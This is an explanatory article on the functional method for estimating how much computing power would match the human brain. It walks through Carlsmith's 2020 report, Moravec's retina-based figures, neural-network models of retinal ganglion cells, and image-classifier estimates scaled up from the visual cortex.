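# The functional method for estimating how much computing power matches the human brain

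## What the functional method does

The functional method estimates how much computing power would be enough to do what the human brain does. It starts with a part of the brain whose job an artificial system can already roughly do. An analyst works out how much computing power that system uses, estimates what fraction of the brain the part makes up, and scales up to the whole brain. For example, if the part is a hundredth of the brain, a hundred times the system's computing power might be enough for all of it.

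The fullest treatment is Joseph Carlsmith's *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, which Open Philanthropy (since renamed Coefficient Giving) published in September 2020. Open Philanthropy makes grants to reduce risks from advanced AI, so it wanted to know when such AI might arrive. Carlsmith trained as a philosopher and says he is not an expert in neuroscience, computer science or physics. He consulted more than 30 experts, most of them neuroscientists, but did not try hard to get a representative sample. He thinks the way he found them may have favoured people sympathetic to lower estimates.

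He also considers three other methods. The mechanistic method counts the operations needed to model the brain's neurons and synapses. The limit method uses the brain's energy budget and the minimum energy physically needed to erase a bit to set an upper bound on the computing power required. The communication method estimates computing capacity from how fast the brain moves information.

### Operations, neurons and spikes

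All four methods estimate computing power in FLOP/s, or floating point operations per second. A floating point operation (FLOP) is one addition, subtraction, multiplication or division of two numbers that a computer stores in something like scientific notation. 1e15 means 1 followed by 15 zeros, and each step in the exponent is one order of magnitude, a factor of ten. A V100, a graphics processor that sold for about $10,000 in 2020, can do about 1e14 FLOP/s. The Fugaku supercomputer, which cost about $1 billion, can do about 4e17 FLOP/s.

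A computer needs memory and the capacity to move data around, as well as FLOP/s. When the neuroscientist Eugene Izhikevich ran a very large brain simulation, he did not have the 10,000 terabytes of memory needed to store the strengths of all the connections, so he had to regenerate the simulated brain's anatomy at every time step. Carlsmith idealises by assuming that a computer has enough memory and can move data fast enough to keep its arithmetic units busy. So even if an estimate of 1e15 FLOP/s is correct, a particular 1e15 FLOP/s machine might not be able to do the brain's work.

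Counting in FLOP/s doesn't assume that neurons do arithmetic, either. It assumes only that enough arithmetic can reproduce what the brain achieves.

The brain has roughly 1e11 neurons (a careful count found about 86 billion). A neuron receives signals mostly through branches called dendrites and sends them down a long fibre called an axon. When the voltage across its outer membrane crosses a threshold, the neuron fires, and a brief electrical pulse, or spike, runs down the axon to the synapses, the junctions with other neurons. There the spike can trigger a release of chemicals that raises or lowers the next neuron's voltage, making it more or less likely to fire. Neuroscientists summarise the size of this effect as the synapse's weight. Weights change with experience, and many neuroscientists think this is the main way the brain learns.

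The human brain has perhaps 1e14 to 1e15 synapses. In a shorter summary of the work, *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes* (2020), Carlsmith puts the average neuron's firing rate between once every ten seconds and once a second. Multiplying the low figures together and then the high ones gives 1e13 to 1e15 spikes arriving at synapses each second. The functional method needs the counts of neurons and synapses, because they are two of the ways to measure the size of a piece of the brain, but it mostly doesn't use the number of spikes per second.

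### Big enough, not "equivalent"

Carlsmith looks for a number of FLOP/s that is enough for any cognitive task the human brain can perform. A task here is a relation between inputs and outputs, so it doesn't matter whether the machine is conscious or goes about the task as a person would. One of his examples is reading a paper submitted to the journal *Nature* and, within a week, producing a review as good as an average peer reviewer's. Another is reading a description of a complex software problem and writing code that solves it within an hour. The number only has to cover the tasks one at a time, so it doesn't have to be enough for a single brain that is ready to do physics like Einstein and everything else at the level of the best human at it.

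All of this also takes the right software for granted, and Carlsmith repeatedly warns that the right software may be very hard to create.

He uses an analogy to explain what kind of answer this gives. Suppose you want to build a brick bridge across a river and wonder whether you have enough bricks. Only one such bridge exists. If it is brick, you can count its bricks. If it is steel, you can try to estimate how many bricks would do the same job. Either way, you might become confident that 100,000 bricks is enough. You would not know that this is the minimum, because you studied one bridge rather than the limits of bridge-building, and a cleverer design might need far fewer.

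The same analogy shows what is wrong with asking for *the* number of FLOP/s "equivalent" to the brain, which is how people often put the question. How many bricks are equivalent to a steel bridge? It depends what you want to know. Carlsmith finds several different things people could mean:

- the least computing that would do the brain's tasks by any route whatever;
- the least that would do them in a suitably brain-like way, which requires someone to say how brain-like is brain-like enough;
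- the amount used by systems that people, or some process like evolution, could actually find;
- some looser analogy with computers, such as the number of "operations" the brain performs, which requires someone to say what counts as an operation.

These can differ a lot, and he finds none of them obviously right. Asking only for a budget that is big enough avoids having to choose among them.

Because of this choice, the estimate can be correct and still be far above the minimum computing power needed. How far depends on how efficient the brain is. Paul Christiano, a technical advisor to Open Philanthropy, expected that the brain performs at least some tasks in close to the most efficient way possible, and uses most of its resources to do so. If so, an estimate based on the brain would also be evidence about the minimum. Carlsmith did not investigate this.

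### Running a system and training it

The functional method estimates the computing power needed to run a finished system. Creating the system takes separate computation, and in machine learning usually much more, because training involves running the system over and over while adjusting it. ResNet-152, a neural network that classifies images, uses about 1e10 FLOP to classify one image. Training it took about 1e19 FLOP, a billion times as much. DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo Zero played about 5 million games against itself in training.

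The distinction between running a system and training it affects how a brain estimate can be used. Hans Moravec and Ray Kurzweil, who made the best-known early forecasts of this kind, emphasised the date at which computers would match the brain's processing power. Both knew that hardware is no use without software, and they offered further arguments. Training turns computation and data into software that nobody knows how to write by hand, so estimating the computation it needs quantifies part of what it takes to get that software. That amount depends in turn on how much computation the system needs to run. Open Philanthropy therefore wanted an estimate of the computation needed for running, which Carlsmith's colleague Ajeya Cotra was using as an input to estimates of when it would become feasible to train advanced systems.

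Running and training are harder to separate in the brain, which keeps learning while it works. Carlsmith points out that learning a new task is itself a task the brain can perform, so an estimate of the computing power needed for *every* task must include learning. Most of the artificial systems used in the functional method stop changing once their training ends. The computing power needed to run them therefore doesn't include learning, which the corresponding brain tissue may be doing all the time.

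### The arithmetic and its assumptions

Carlsmith does the sums case by case. Condensed into one line, they come to this:

**whole-brain FLOP/s = system's FLOP/s × performance adjustment ÷ brain share**

The *system's FLOP/s* is the computing power the artificial system uses when it works at the brain's pace. If a network needs 1e11 FLOP to process one item, and the brain processes ten items a second, the system's FLOP/s is 1e12. The *performance adjustment* is a factor that multiplies that figure upward because the system doesn't yet fully match the biological function. The *brain share* is the fraction of the whole brain's capacity used for the function. This can be smaller than the fraction of tissue involved. If a region makes up 2% of the brain but uses only half its capacity for the function, the brain share is 1%.

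For example, if a hypothetical artificial system uses 1e12 FLOP/s and fully does the job of 1% of the brain, the performance adjustment is 1 and the brain share is 0.01. The estimate for the whole brain is then 1e12 × 1 ÷ 0.01 = 1e14 FLOP/s.

Now suppose the system's computing power, the only input anyone can measure precisely, is still exactly 1e12, but the other two inputs are uncertain. The system may need no improvement, or a version that matched the brain may need 100 times as much computing power. The function may take up anywhere from 0.1% to 10% of the brain. The estimate can then fall anywhere from 1e13 (no adjustment, 10% share) to 1e17 (100-fold adjustment, 0.1% share).

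The functional method is still attractive because it lets you skip a lot of neuroscience. The worm *Caenorhabditis elegans* has only 302 neurons, and biologists have had a map of their connections since 1986, yet when Carlsmith wrote, nobody had built a simulated worm that behaved like the real one across a wide range of conditions. Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording tried standard neuroscience techniques on a simulation of an old microprocessor, where they could observe and manipulate anything. They found interesting structure in the data but not a meaningful account of how the chip processed information. Anyone who estimates the brain's requirements from its parts has to decide which biological details matter, despite this limited understanding. The functional method lets you treat the tissue as a black box, provided you know what it outputs.

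Another attraction of the functional method is that its computing figures come from systems engineers have built. Carlsmith thinks this makes its estimates especially relevant to how much computing power the first human-built systems to match the brain will use. This is the version of the question that bears most directly on when such systems will arrive.

The functional method estimates the brain's computing power by counting the computation used by an artificial system that does the job of one brain region, then scaling that figure up to the whole brain. The count for the artificial system is solid, but the total is an extrapolation. It holds only if we know what the region does, the artificial system does the same thing, and the region is representative of the whole brain.

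The functional method requires knowing what a brain region does, but for most of the brain, outside the sensory and motor systems at its edges, neuroscientists can't say what overall task a given circuit performs. The method works best if each area has its own specialised job, an older view that several of the experts Carlsmith spoke to thought inaccurate. If the analyst overlooks a region's other jobs, they will attribute too much of the brain to the one job that the machine does, and the whole-brain estimate will be too low.

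The functional method requires a machine that performs a task as well as the brain tissue it is compared with, though it can work differently and make different mistakes. If the machine performs worse, someone has to guess how much more computing power would close the gap, often with little evidence. Wasteful engineering is a less serious problem, because it makes the estimate higher than necessary but still sufficient for the task.

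Scaling up assumes that the rest of the brain needs about as much computing per unit as the region does, and the estimate depends on which unit the analyst chooses, such as mass or neuron count. The cerebellum, a structure at the back of the brain that is important for movement, has about 80% of the brain's neurons but only about 10% of its mass. The cerebral cortex has about 82% of the mass but, with some 16 billion neurons, under a fifth of the neurons. If a machine did the whole job of the cortex, it would be doing 0.82 of the brain's work by mass or about 0.19 by neuron count, so the two whole-brain estimates would differ by a factor of about four. That difference is small next to the other uncertainties. The bigger worry is that neurons elsewhere in the brain might each do much more or much less than those in the region, and no choice of unit corrects for that.

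Doubts on these three points are the main reason Carlsmith gives functional estimates less weight than mechanistic ones.

### Where the idea came from

Dario Amodei, another of Open Philanthropy's technical advisors, suggested the names "functional method" and "mechanistic method". His arguments of both kinds also prompted the project, though Carlsmith says the project broadened considerably and that readers should not take its conclusions as Amodei's.

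People had been making estimates of this type for decades without a common name for them. In 1989 the computer scientist Ralph Merkle based one on the retina, the sheet of nerve tissue at the back of the eye. In 2005 Kurzweil used software for locating sounds and a simulation of part of the cerebellum. In 2019 Eric Drexler, best known for his work on nanotechnology, based several on neural networks that recognise images, transcribe speech and translate text.

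Moravec, a roboticist, had published an estimate based on the retina the year before Merkle. He later explained why he chose the retina in *Brains, Eyes and Computers* (1998). It is one of the best-understood pieces of nervous tissue. Its position at the edge of the nervous system lets researchers study it even in living animals, and its output leaves through a single nerve of about a million fibres. Roboticists had also written programs that did similar operations for machine vision, which Moravec described as "handing us a rough conversion factor" between nerve tissue and computing.

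## Estimates based on the retina

The retina has about 100 million neurons. Light-sensitive cells called photoreceptors pass signals through several kinds of intermediate cell to about a million retinal ganglion cells, whose fibres make up the optic nerve. A ganglion cell responds to light in one small patch of the image, its receptive field, and typically compares the centre of the patch with the area around it, the surround. One type, the ON cell, fires faster when a bright spot falls on the centre, slower when the spot falls on the surround, and only weakly when light covers both. Ganglion cells therefore respond much more to edges than to evenly lit areas. They also fire most when the light has just changed, so they respond strongly to moving edges.

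### Moravec's calculation

Moravec treated the retina as doing two things, detecting edges and detecting motion. In his experience, robot vision programs took about 100 computer instructions per detection of either kind. He matched each fibre of the optic nerve to one patch of the image and allowed ten detections per patch per second, because people can't tell separate images apart when they come faster than that. This gives

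**1e6 ganglion cells × 100 calculations × 10 detections per second = 1e9 calculations per second**

for the whole retina. He was counting instructions rather than FLOP, but the sum is too rough for this to matter much. Barak Pearlmutter, a computer scientist, thought Moravec's figures for robot vision were likely accurate, according to Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Prof. Barak Pearlmutter, September 23, 2019*. The rate of ten a second is easier to question. As Carlsmith notes, Moravec acknowledged that people can see a light flickering at up to about 50 flashes a second. Fifty detections a second would raise the total to 5e9.

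Moravec multiplied his retina estimate by 100,000, roughly the ratio of the brain's size to the retina's, and got 1e14 calculations per second for the whole brain. In *Robot Predictions Evolution* (2004), he recounts that he first estimated about 1e12 in the 1970s by counting switching operations in the brain. In the mid-1980s, he estimated the retina's computation and scaled it up by neuron count, which gave 1e13. In the 1990s, he scaled by volume instead, because neurons in the brain tend to be much larger than neurons in the retina, and the estimate rose to 1e14. The 1e13 figure is a little hard to reconstruct, because his 1998 text gives the retina 1e8 neurons and the brain 1e11, a ratio of 1,000, which would imply 1e12 for the whole brain.

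Moravec also checked his retina estimate against chess in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (1998). IBM's Deep Blue, which beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, examined 200 million positions a second. An ordinary chess program needed about 16,000 instructions per position, so Deep Blue's chess performance was equivalent to about 3e12 instructions per second, a thirtieth of the estimate for the brain. Moravec found it plausible that Kasparov could apply his brain to chess with an efficiency of one thirtieth, and took this as support for the retina estimate. The support is weak because he had no independent measure of how efficiently a brain plays chess, and one thirtieth is the ratio that makes the two figures agree.

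A more basic problem is that edges and motion are only part of the retina's work. Carlsmith lists several computations that Moravec left out:

- The retina anticipates motion. Turning light into neural signals takes time, yet the activity among ganglion cells keeps up with a moving object's true position, or even its leading edge.
- When a regular series of flashes skips one, some ganglion cells fire at the moment the missing flash was due.
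- The retina adapts to light levels that vary over about nine orders of magnitude in a day, although a spiking neuron can signal a range of only about two.
- While the eye jumps from one point to another, the retina inhibits many types of ganglion cell.

These may not add much. Markus Meister, a biologist at Caltech who studies the retina, told Carlsmith that three variables are enough to model light adaptation about 80% correctly. In Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Professor Markus Meister, September 24, 2019*, he expects the forward flow of signals through the circuit to account for most of the computing in a working model of the retina. The computing needed for the forward flow itself still has to be estimated, and Moravec based his estimate on only two operations.

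### Two neural networks that predict ganglion cells

Researchers have since trained neural networks to predict when ganglion cells will fire. Carlsmith bases his higher estimates on two of these networks. Both predict responses to natural scenes, which are harder to model than responses to the spots, flashes and moving bars traditionally used in laboratory experiments.

Maheswaranathan and colleagues (2019) trained a convolutional network, which slides the same small filters across an image, to predict the responses of cells in salamander retinas. Its predictions had a correlation above 0.7 with the cells' responses. The retina's own reliability on this measure is about 0.8, so the network was fairly close to the maximum.

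Stephen Baccus, a Stanford neurobiologist who helped create the network, and his colleagues calculated how much computation it requires. Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Professor Stephen Baccus, January 22, 2020* gives the calculation layer by layer. The input is 40 successive frames of 50 × 50 pixels, each covering 10 milliseconds.

- The first layer has 8 sets of 36 × 36 units. Each unit applies a filter of 15 × 15 pixels to all 40 frames. This takes 1.87e8 FLOP.
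- The second layer has 8 sets of 26 × 26 units, each applying an 11 × 11 filter to the output of the first. This takes 1.05e7 FLOP.
- The last layer combines all 5,408 second-layer units into a prediction for one ganglion cell, with a multiplication and an addition for each. This takes 10,816 FLOP.

The total is 1.97e8 FLOP for each 10-millisecond step, or about 2e10 FLOP/s. Almost all of it goes on the first layer, and every ganglion cell that the network predicts can use the same first layer. An additional cell costs only another 10,816 FLOP per step, about 1e6 FLOP/s. The cost per cell therefore depends heavily on how many cells one assumes are sharing the network:

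| Ganglion cells sharing the network | Whole network, FLOP/s | Per cell, FLOP/s | Implied for 1e6 cells, FLOP/s |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1.97e10 | 2e10 | 2e16 |
| 10 | 1.97e10 | 2e9 | 2e15 |
| 676 | 2.04e10 | 3e7 | 3e13 |
| 2,500 | 2.24e10 | 9e6 | 9e12 |

A typical experiment involves 5 to 15 cells. Baccus could easily imagine using 676 cells, the number of positions in the second layer, or 2,500, the number of pixels in a frame. Carlsmith uses 2,500, rounds the computation to 1e7 FLOP/s per cell, and gets 1e13 FLOP/s for the retina. He says he isn't sure how to choose the number of cells. Using ten would have made his estimate about 200 times higher.

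1e13 FLOP/s would run about 400 copies of the network, each serving 2,500 cells, with one pixel of input per ganglion cell. In bright light, a human retina takes its input from about 5 million cones, a type of photoreceptor. One pixel per cone would require 2,000 copies and about 4e13 FLOP/s. Baccus warns that a larger input would require more computation, though an individual cell needs only the part of the image that its receptive field covers.

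The other network predicts primate cells, which are a better guide to human ones. Batty, Merel and colleagues (2017), in *Multilayer Recurrent Network Models of Primate Retinal Ganglion Cell Responses*, used a recurrent network, which carries information forward from one time step to the next. It captured about 80% of the explainable variance in the responses of parasol cells, one class of primate ganglion cell. (Explainable variance is the part of the variation in firing that the stimulus accounts for, as opposed to noise.)

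Carlsmith estimated this network's computing requirements himself, and none of the paper's authors has confirmed the estimate. The first layer has 50 units. Each takes in a patch of 31 × 31 pixels and 50 values from the previous step, so the layer needs about 50,000 multiply-and-add operations. The second layer needs another 5,000. Counting multiplications and additions separately gives about 1.1e5 FLOP per step, or about 1.3e8 FLOP/s at 1,200 steps a second. Carlsmith leaves out a small term and gets 1.2e8, which he rounds to 1e8. He assigns the whole network to one ganglion cell, so a million cells need 1e14 FLOP/s.

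That assignment may attribute too much computation to each cell, because Batty and colleagues designed their networks to share features across neurons. The computation per cell falls if neighbouring cells can use the same computed features, as it did for the salamander network, but not if each cell needs its own image patch run through the network.

Both networks also fall short of a real retina in ways that could mean matching one takes more computing power. Their inputs are small and grey, neither adapts to changes in lighting, and researchers had tested them on only a narrow range of scenes. Baccus's group, for instance, had done very little testing in dim light and hadn't yet checked whether the network reproduces correlations between cells, which most people in the field think matter. Baccus also points out that a model can fail in an important way, such as missing a tiger in the bushes,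 and still lose very little correlation in its accuracy score.

The experts disagreed about how much work remains. Baccus thought full models of the retina's responses to natural scenes were in sight, and larger networks of the same type as his would probably be enough. E.J. Chichilnisky, a Stanford neuroscientist who is developing an artificial retina and is one of Batty's co-authors, says in Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Professor E.J. Chichilnisky, January 23, 2020* that the field is "not that close" to reproducing the retina's code. His laboratory had recorded about 50 billion spikes from some 500,000 ganglion cells, and he thought even this might not be enough data.

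### Scaling up to the brain

The next step is to multiply by the ratio of the brain to the retina, which is the same as dividing by the brain share in the general formula. Carlsmith measures this ratio in five ways. The results below are in calculations or FLOP per second.

| Basis for scaling | Brain ÷ retina | From Moravec (1e9) | From Maheswaranathan and colleagues (1e13) | From Batty and colleagues (1e14) |
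| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mass | 4e3 to 1e5 | 4e12 to 1e14 | 4e16 to 1e18 | 4e17 to 1e19 |
| Volume | 4e3 to 1e5 | 4e12 to 1e14 | 4e16 to 1e18 | 4e17 to 1e19 |
| Neurons | 1e3 to 1e4 | 1e12 to 1e13 | 1e16 to 1e17 | 1e17 to 1e18 |
| Synapses | 1e5 to 1e6 | 1e14 to 1e15 | 1e18 to 1e19 | 1e19 to 1e20 |
| Energy use | 4e3 | 4e12 | 4e16 | 4e17 |

Moravec's figure gives an estimate of 1e12 to 1e15 for the whole brain, and the two networks give 1e16 to 1e20. The lowest and highest results differ by eight orders of magnitude, five from the choice of retina model and three from the choice of scaling factor.

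The scaling factor for mass has a wide range because Moravec puts the retina's weight at 0.02 grams and the engineer Rahul Sarpeshkar puts it at 0.4 grams. They disagree mostly about area. Moravec describes a retina less than a centimetre square, and Sarpeshkar's covers 25 square centimetres. With Sarpeshkar's weight, Moravec's estimate for the brain drops from 1e14 to about 4e12. Measuring retinas could at least reduce this part of the uncertainty.

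The range for neurons depends on whether photoreceptors are counted. The retina has about 1e8 signalling cells with them and tens of millions without them. The synapse ratio uses Sarpeshkar's figure of about a billion synapses in the retina, but Carlsmith couldn't trace where that figure came from. For energy, Carlsmith compares 3.4 milliwatts for the retina with 14.6 watts for the brain.

### Volume or neuron count

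Moravec defended his use of volume to compare the retina with the brain in *Peer Commentary on Moravec's Paper* (1998), a collection of comments on his 1998 article and his replies. Anders Sandberg, who worked on computational neuroscience, objected that volumes cannot be compared because tissue structure differs, and preferred to count neurons. He estimated that the brain has 1e11 to 1e12 neurons, 1,000 to 10,000 times the retina's 1e8, and concluded that Moravec's estimate of 1e14 might be one or two orders of magnitude too low.

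This looks like a slip. Multiplying 1e9 by 1,000 to 10,000 gives 1e12 to 1e13, so on Sandberg's counts Moravec's estimate was too large by one or two orders of magnitude. Carlsmith also thinks 1e12 neurons is too many. Sandberg had a separate argument for a higher number, which doesn't use the retina. He divided the cortex into about 1e8 columns of neurons, with 1e14 links between them each carrying 100 spikes a second, and allowed one instruction per spike, which gives 1e16 instructions per second.

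Moravec replied that evolution can make two small neurons as easily as one twice as large, using the same amount of materials and energy. He therefore expected evolution to have maximized useful computation per unit of volume rather than per neuron. He suggested that one neuron with 10,000 synapses might do the work of 50 neurons with 50 synapses each.

That example arguably supports scaling by synapses more than by volume. On the figures behind Carlsmith's table, the retina has about 10 synapses per neuron and the brain has 1,000 to 10,000. If most computation happens at synapses, neuron count badly understates the ratio of brain to retina. Scaling by synapses instead, Moravec's method gives 1e14 to 1e15, with his volume-based estimate of 1e14 at the bottom of the range. A weakness of counting synapses is that it assumes they are about as active in the brain as in the retina. Drexler presumed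 in 2019 that a typical piece of brain has less activity per unit of volume than a working retina.

### How typical the retina is

None of these ratios gives a reliable estimate if brain tissue does much more computing per unit than retinal tissue. Sandberg also raised this problem. The retina is highly optimised, fairly uniform and has to be flat, whereas the cortex is a dense three-dimensional network that might have significantly more computing power.

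Moravec agreed that the retina is not typical of the brain and said he would have used another structure if he had had convincing computer programs to compare it with. But he thought the bias could go either way. Vision is so important, and the retina has to be so thin, that evolution may have packed more computation into it than into average tissue, in which case his estimate for the brain was too high. Or the rest of the brain may have evolved better designs because it doesn't need to be transparent, in which case the estimate was too low.

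The retina experts mostly had some sympathy for scaling up from the retina to the brain. Meister did not consider the retina particularly simple, as it probably has a hundred cell types, very intricate circuits and almost every neurotransmitter (signalling chemical) that biologists know of. Chichilnisky thought it a good test of how much detail a model of the brain needs, but said that the data weren't available yet and wouldn't be for a while. He also admitted that, as a retina expert, he is biased towards thinking that the retina is valuable to study. Baccus answered "maybe" when Carlsmith asked whether neurons in the cortex need about as much computing as neurons in the retina, and thought that comparing volumes might work.

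Meister was sympathetic to scaling up from the retina to put an upper limit on how hard the brain is to simulate, but he hadn't done the calculation. He thought that counting the spikes arriving at synapses was roughly the right way to set a computing budget. There are 1e13 to 1e15 of those a second, so he presumably wasn't expecting an estimate as high as 1e20.

The brain is probably much more plastic than the retina, meaning experience changes it more. Chichilnisky considers this a difference of degree. Pearlmutter guessed that adding learning to a system would about double its computing needs, because the learning algorithms that work at large scale today have roughly that overhead. Some cortical neurons also have branches that behave differently from the rest of the cell. Meister would model such a neuron as two simple neurons, which would also double the computation for that neuron.

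Baccus thought feedback might be the trickiest difference. Signals in the retina travel mostly in one direction, while regions of the cortex send signals back to one another. This could make the timing of spikes matter to within a millisecond, whereas his network averages over ten milliseconds. Even then, he expected a model could keep track of timing without simulating the biology in detail. These corrections are small compared with the gap between Moravec's figure and those from the networks. They are also guesses by experts on the retina, which is much better understood than the cortex.

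### Why the high figures are weak evidence

Carlsmith treats the network-based estimates of 1e16 to 1e20 FLOP/s as only weak evidence that the brain needs more than the 1e13 to 1e17 FLOP/s he gets from the mechanistic method. He accepts that they could be too low, if matching the retina under all conditions takes bigger networks or if the brain is more complicated than the retina. But he is very unsure what running these networks for a whole retina would look like, and he suspects that the networks use more computing power than the retina's task requires, possibly much more.

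The size of the gap is one reason for suspicion. Moravec allowed 1,000 calculations per second for each ganglion cell, while the networks use 1e7 and 1e8 FLOP/s per cell. Carlsmith would be somewhat surprised if Moravec's estimates of the computation needed to detect edges and motion were right and the functions he left out multiplied the total by 10,000 or 100,000.

Part of the gap comes from how often each model updates. Moravec's updates 10 times a second, the salamander network 100 times and the primate network 1,200 times. With Carlsmith's assumptions about sharing, the two networks need nearly the same amount of computation per update, about 1e5 FLOP for each ganglion cell, so the tenfold difference between them comes almost entirely from the update rate. Both use about 1,000 times as much computation per update as Moravec's model, which uses 100 calculations.

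The tasks also differ, since Moravec asked what it takes to extract useful features from an image, while the networks predict the firing of particular cells. An artificial retina would have to produce the right spikes if it were wired to a real optic nerve, but a machine with a camera and its own software for using the images would not. Predicting every spike is therefore a stricter standard than performing the brain's tasks requires, at least for the retina.

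The FLOP counts reflect choices about input size and architecture. For example, the salamander network filters the last 400 milliseconds of video again at every step, while the primate network processes only the current frame and 50 values carried forward. Nobody had looked for the smallest network that could reach a given level of accuracy, so these networks may be larger than necessary. Baccus thought he could probably simplify his by building in some of the retina's nonlinear mechanisms.

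Carlsmith also compares the salamander network with image classifiers, which take in much larger pictures but can process ten a second with about 1e10 FLOP/s, half what the salamander network uses. The difference is less striking than it sounds, because the salamander network's input of forty 50 × 50 frames contains 100,000 values, against about 150,000 in a typical classifier's colour image, and the network runs ten times as often.

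He didn't dismiss the high figures altogether. Networks trained to imitate a detailed model of a single neuron have also needed a lot of computing power. Perhaps all of these networks use more computation than necessary, or perhaps neurons do something complicated that simpler models miss. He thought further experiments would help settle the question, especially ones that tried to make the models efficient.

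### Retina models since 2020

Later work has strengthened the case that Moravec's two operations are too few. *Retinal processing of natural scenes* (Virgili and Marre, 2025) reports that models built around a single linear filter fail on natural scenes, and that models of natural video seem to need at least three layers. It also cites a count of 23 to 32 types of ganglion cell in the macaque monkey. Types that respond alike to simple stimuli can respond differently to more natural ones.

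The same review gives reasons not to infer much from the size of a network that fits the data. A flexible network can make the same predictions with many different internal settings, and it may still predict poorly outside the conditions it was trained on. One deep network correctly predicted how ganglion cells respond to a missing flash, but later experiments pointed to a different mechanism from the one its internal workings suggested.

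Recent comparisons of retina models have mostly been about accuracy. *Modeling Retinal Ganglion Cells with Neural Differential Equations* (2025) rebuilt the salamander network as a baseline for other designs and kept its input of 40 frames of 50 × 50 pixels. *Higher-Order Convolution Improves Neural Predictivity in the Retina* (2025) tested several architectures with different amounts of training data, which bears on how much recording a model needs rather than how many FLOP it uses.

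*Neuromorphic Decoding and Dynamical Image Reconstruction* (2026) compared 18 network architectures on the reverse task, reconstructing an image from the spikes of 1,836 ganglion cells. The networks differed in size by a factor of more than 100, but the quality of their images varied little, which suggests that the information in the recordings limited quality more than network capacity did. If the same is true of predicting spikes from images, much smaller networks than those of 2017 and 2019 might do as well, and the estimates of 1e16 to 1e20 would come down. But decoding spikes is a different task from predicting them, and a network's size is only a loose guide to its FLOP/s. Revising the estimates would require shrinking a network that predicts ganglion cell responses until its accuracy drops, then counting the FLOP/s it uses at that point.

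## Estimates based on image, speech and translation systems

Neuroscientists understand the retina fairly well, but it may not be typical of the brain. The visual cortex, the part of the cerebral cortex that processes signals from the eyes, has tissue more like the rest of the cortex than the retina is, although nobody knows exactly what job it does. In 2020, image classifiers, which are neural networks that name what a photograph shows, came closest to doing part of that job. Carlsmith used one for a second functional estimate.

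### Why classifiers and the visual cortex seemed comparable

By 2020, image classifiers were about as accurate as people on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The usual test has 1,000 categories, and an answer counts as correct if the true label is among the five given for each picture. The best-known human score is 94.9%, apparently set by the computer scientist Andrej Karpathy. He reported that colleagues with less practice and patience made up to three times as many errors, and guessed that a team of dedicated experts might reach 97%.

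Classifiers also predict activity in the visual cortex well. Signals from the eyes reach V1 first and then pass through areas such as V4 to the inferior temporal cortex (IT), a late stage of visual processing. To compare a network with one of these areas, researchers show the same pictures to a monkey and to the network. They then fit a simple formula that predicts each neuron's firing from the activity of the network's units.

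Yamins and colleagues (2014) used a network that categorises objects to predict neural responses. Its top layer predicted 48.5% of the explainable variance in IT, nearly twice as much as the best earlier models, and the layer below predicted 51.7% in V4, so the order of the layers matched the order of the brain areas. Cadena and colleagues (2019) found that features from a classifier predicted 51.6% of the explainable variance in V1, slightly more than the 49.8% from a network that they trained directly on the neural recordings. The classifier was only modestly better than an older kind of model, built from simple edge detectors called Gabor filters, which predicted 45.6%.

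Some individual units in classifiers also resemble neurons. Olah and colleagues (2020) found that 44% of the units in the first layer of one classifier were Gabor filters, which neuroscientists have long used to model V1. They also found curve detectors in every serious vision network they examined closely, and many neurons in V4 respond to curves. Bashivan and colleagues (2019) used a network to design images that made V4 neurons fire more than they do for natural images.

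One explanation, from Yamins and DiCarlo (2016), is that there are only a few efficiently learnable ways to recognise objects, so evolution and machine training arrive at similar ones. Kording was more sceptical. In notes that Open Philanthropy published from a conversation with him, he points out that knowing a computer is off at night is enough to explain half the variance in its transistors' activity, so a model can predict a lot of activity without capturing the computation behind it.

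### The estimate

Carlsmith chose EfficientNet-B2, a classifier designed to use few operations. It scores about 95% on the ImageNet test and needs 1e9 FLOP per image. Vision scientists broadly agree that people can recognise about ten images a second, according to Won Mok Shim, one of the experts he consulted. People do better than chance with pictures shown for only 13 milliseconds, but Carlsmith considers better than chance too low a standard. At ten images a second, the classifier uses

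**1e9 FLOP per image × 10 images per second = 1e10 FLOP/s**

The share of the brain assigned to vision depends on how many neurons the visual cortex has. A 1995 estimate put the human primary visual cortex (V1) at about 3e8 neurons, or 0.3% of the brain's total. More recent counts in chimpanzees, whose cortex has about half as many neurons as ours, suggest 1e9 to 3e9 for humans. Carlsmith uses 0.3% to 3% for V1. He found no good count for the whole visual cortex, so he uses a rough estimate of 1% to 10% of the brain's neurons. The top of that range is more than half of the cerebral cortex's neurons, which seems high to him, although Kording told him that roughly half of the brain is involved in vision.

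Carlsmith then needs to know how much of the visual cortex's capacity goes to tasks like image classification, and how much more computing power a classifier would need to fully match a person. He has little evidence about either, so he sets out three scenarios.

| Scenario | Share of visual cortex used for classification | Brain share | Performance adjustment | Whole brain, FLOP/s |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
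| Low | 10% | 0.1% to 1% | 10 | 1e13 to 1e14 |
| Middle | 1% | 0.01% to 0.1% | 100 | 1e15 to 1e16 |
| High | 0.3% (1% of V1) | 0.003% to 0.03% | 1,000 | 3e16 to 3e17 |

In the middle scenario, classification takes up 1% of the visual cortex. If the visual cortex has 10% of the brain's neurons, the brain share is 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.001, and the estimate is 1e10 × 100 ÷ 0.001 = 1e15 FLOP/s. If it has 1% of the neurons, the brain share is 0.0001 and the estimate is 1e16 FLOP/s.

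The estimates span about four and a half orders of magnitude. The performance adjustment accounts for two of these, the share of the visual cortex for one and a half, and the neuron counts for one. More accurate neuron counts could therefore remove only about one order of magnitude of the uncertainty. Carlsmith calls his figures for the other two inputs "very made-up".

The low and high scenarios each combine assumptions that move the estimate in the same direction. If classification takes 1% of V1 but the classifier needs only ten times as much computing power, the estimate is 3e14 to 3e15. Measuring the brain by mass, energy use or synapses instead of neurons would probably lower all the estimates, because the cortex is a larger share of the brain by those measures.

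### How much of the visual cortex a classifier covers

The visual cortex does much more than classify images. Even V1 carries signals that have little to do with what the eyes see. In mice, V1 neurons that respond to images also reflect how the animal is moving. When mice ran down a virtual corridor with identical landmarks in two places, most V1 neurons responded more strongly to the landmarks in one place than in the other, so their activity depended on the mouse's location. Human V1 fills in the intermediate positions when an object appears to jump from one position to another. It also combines the images from the two eyes and detects motion, whereas a classifier receives a single still picture.

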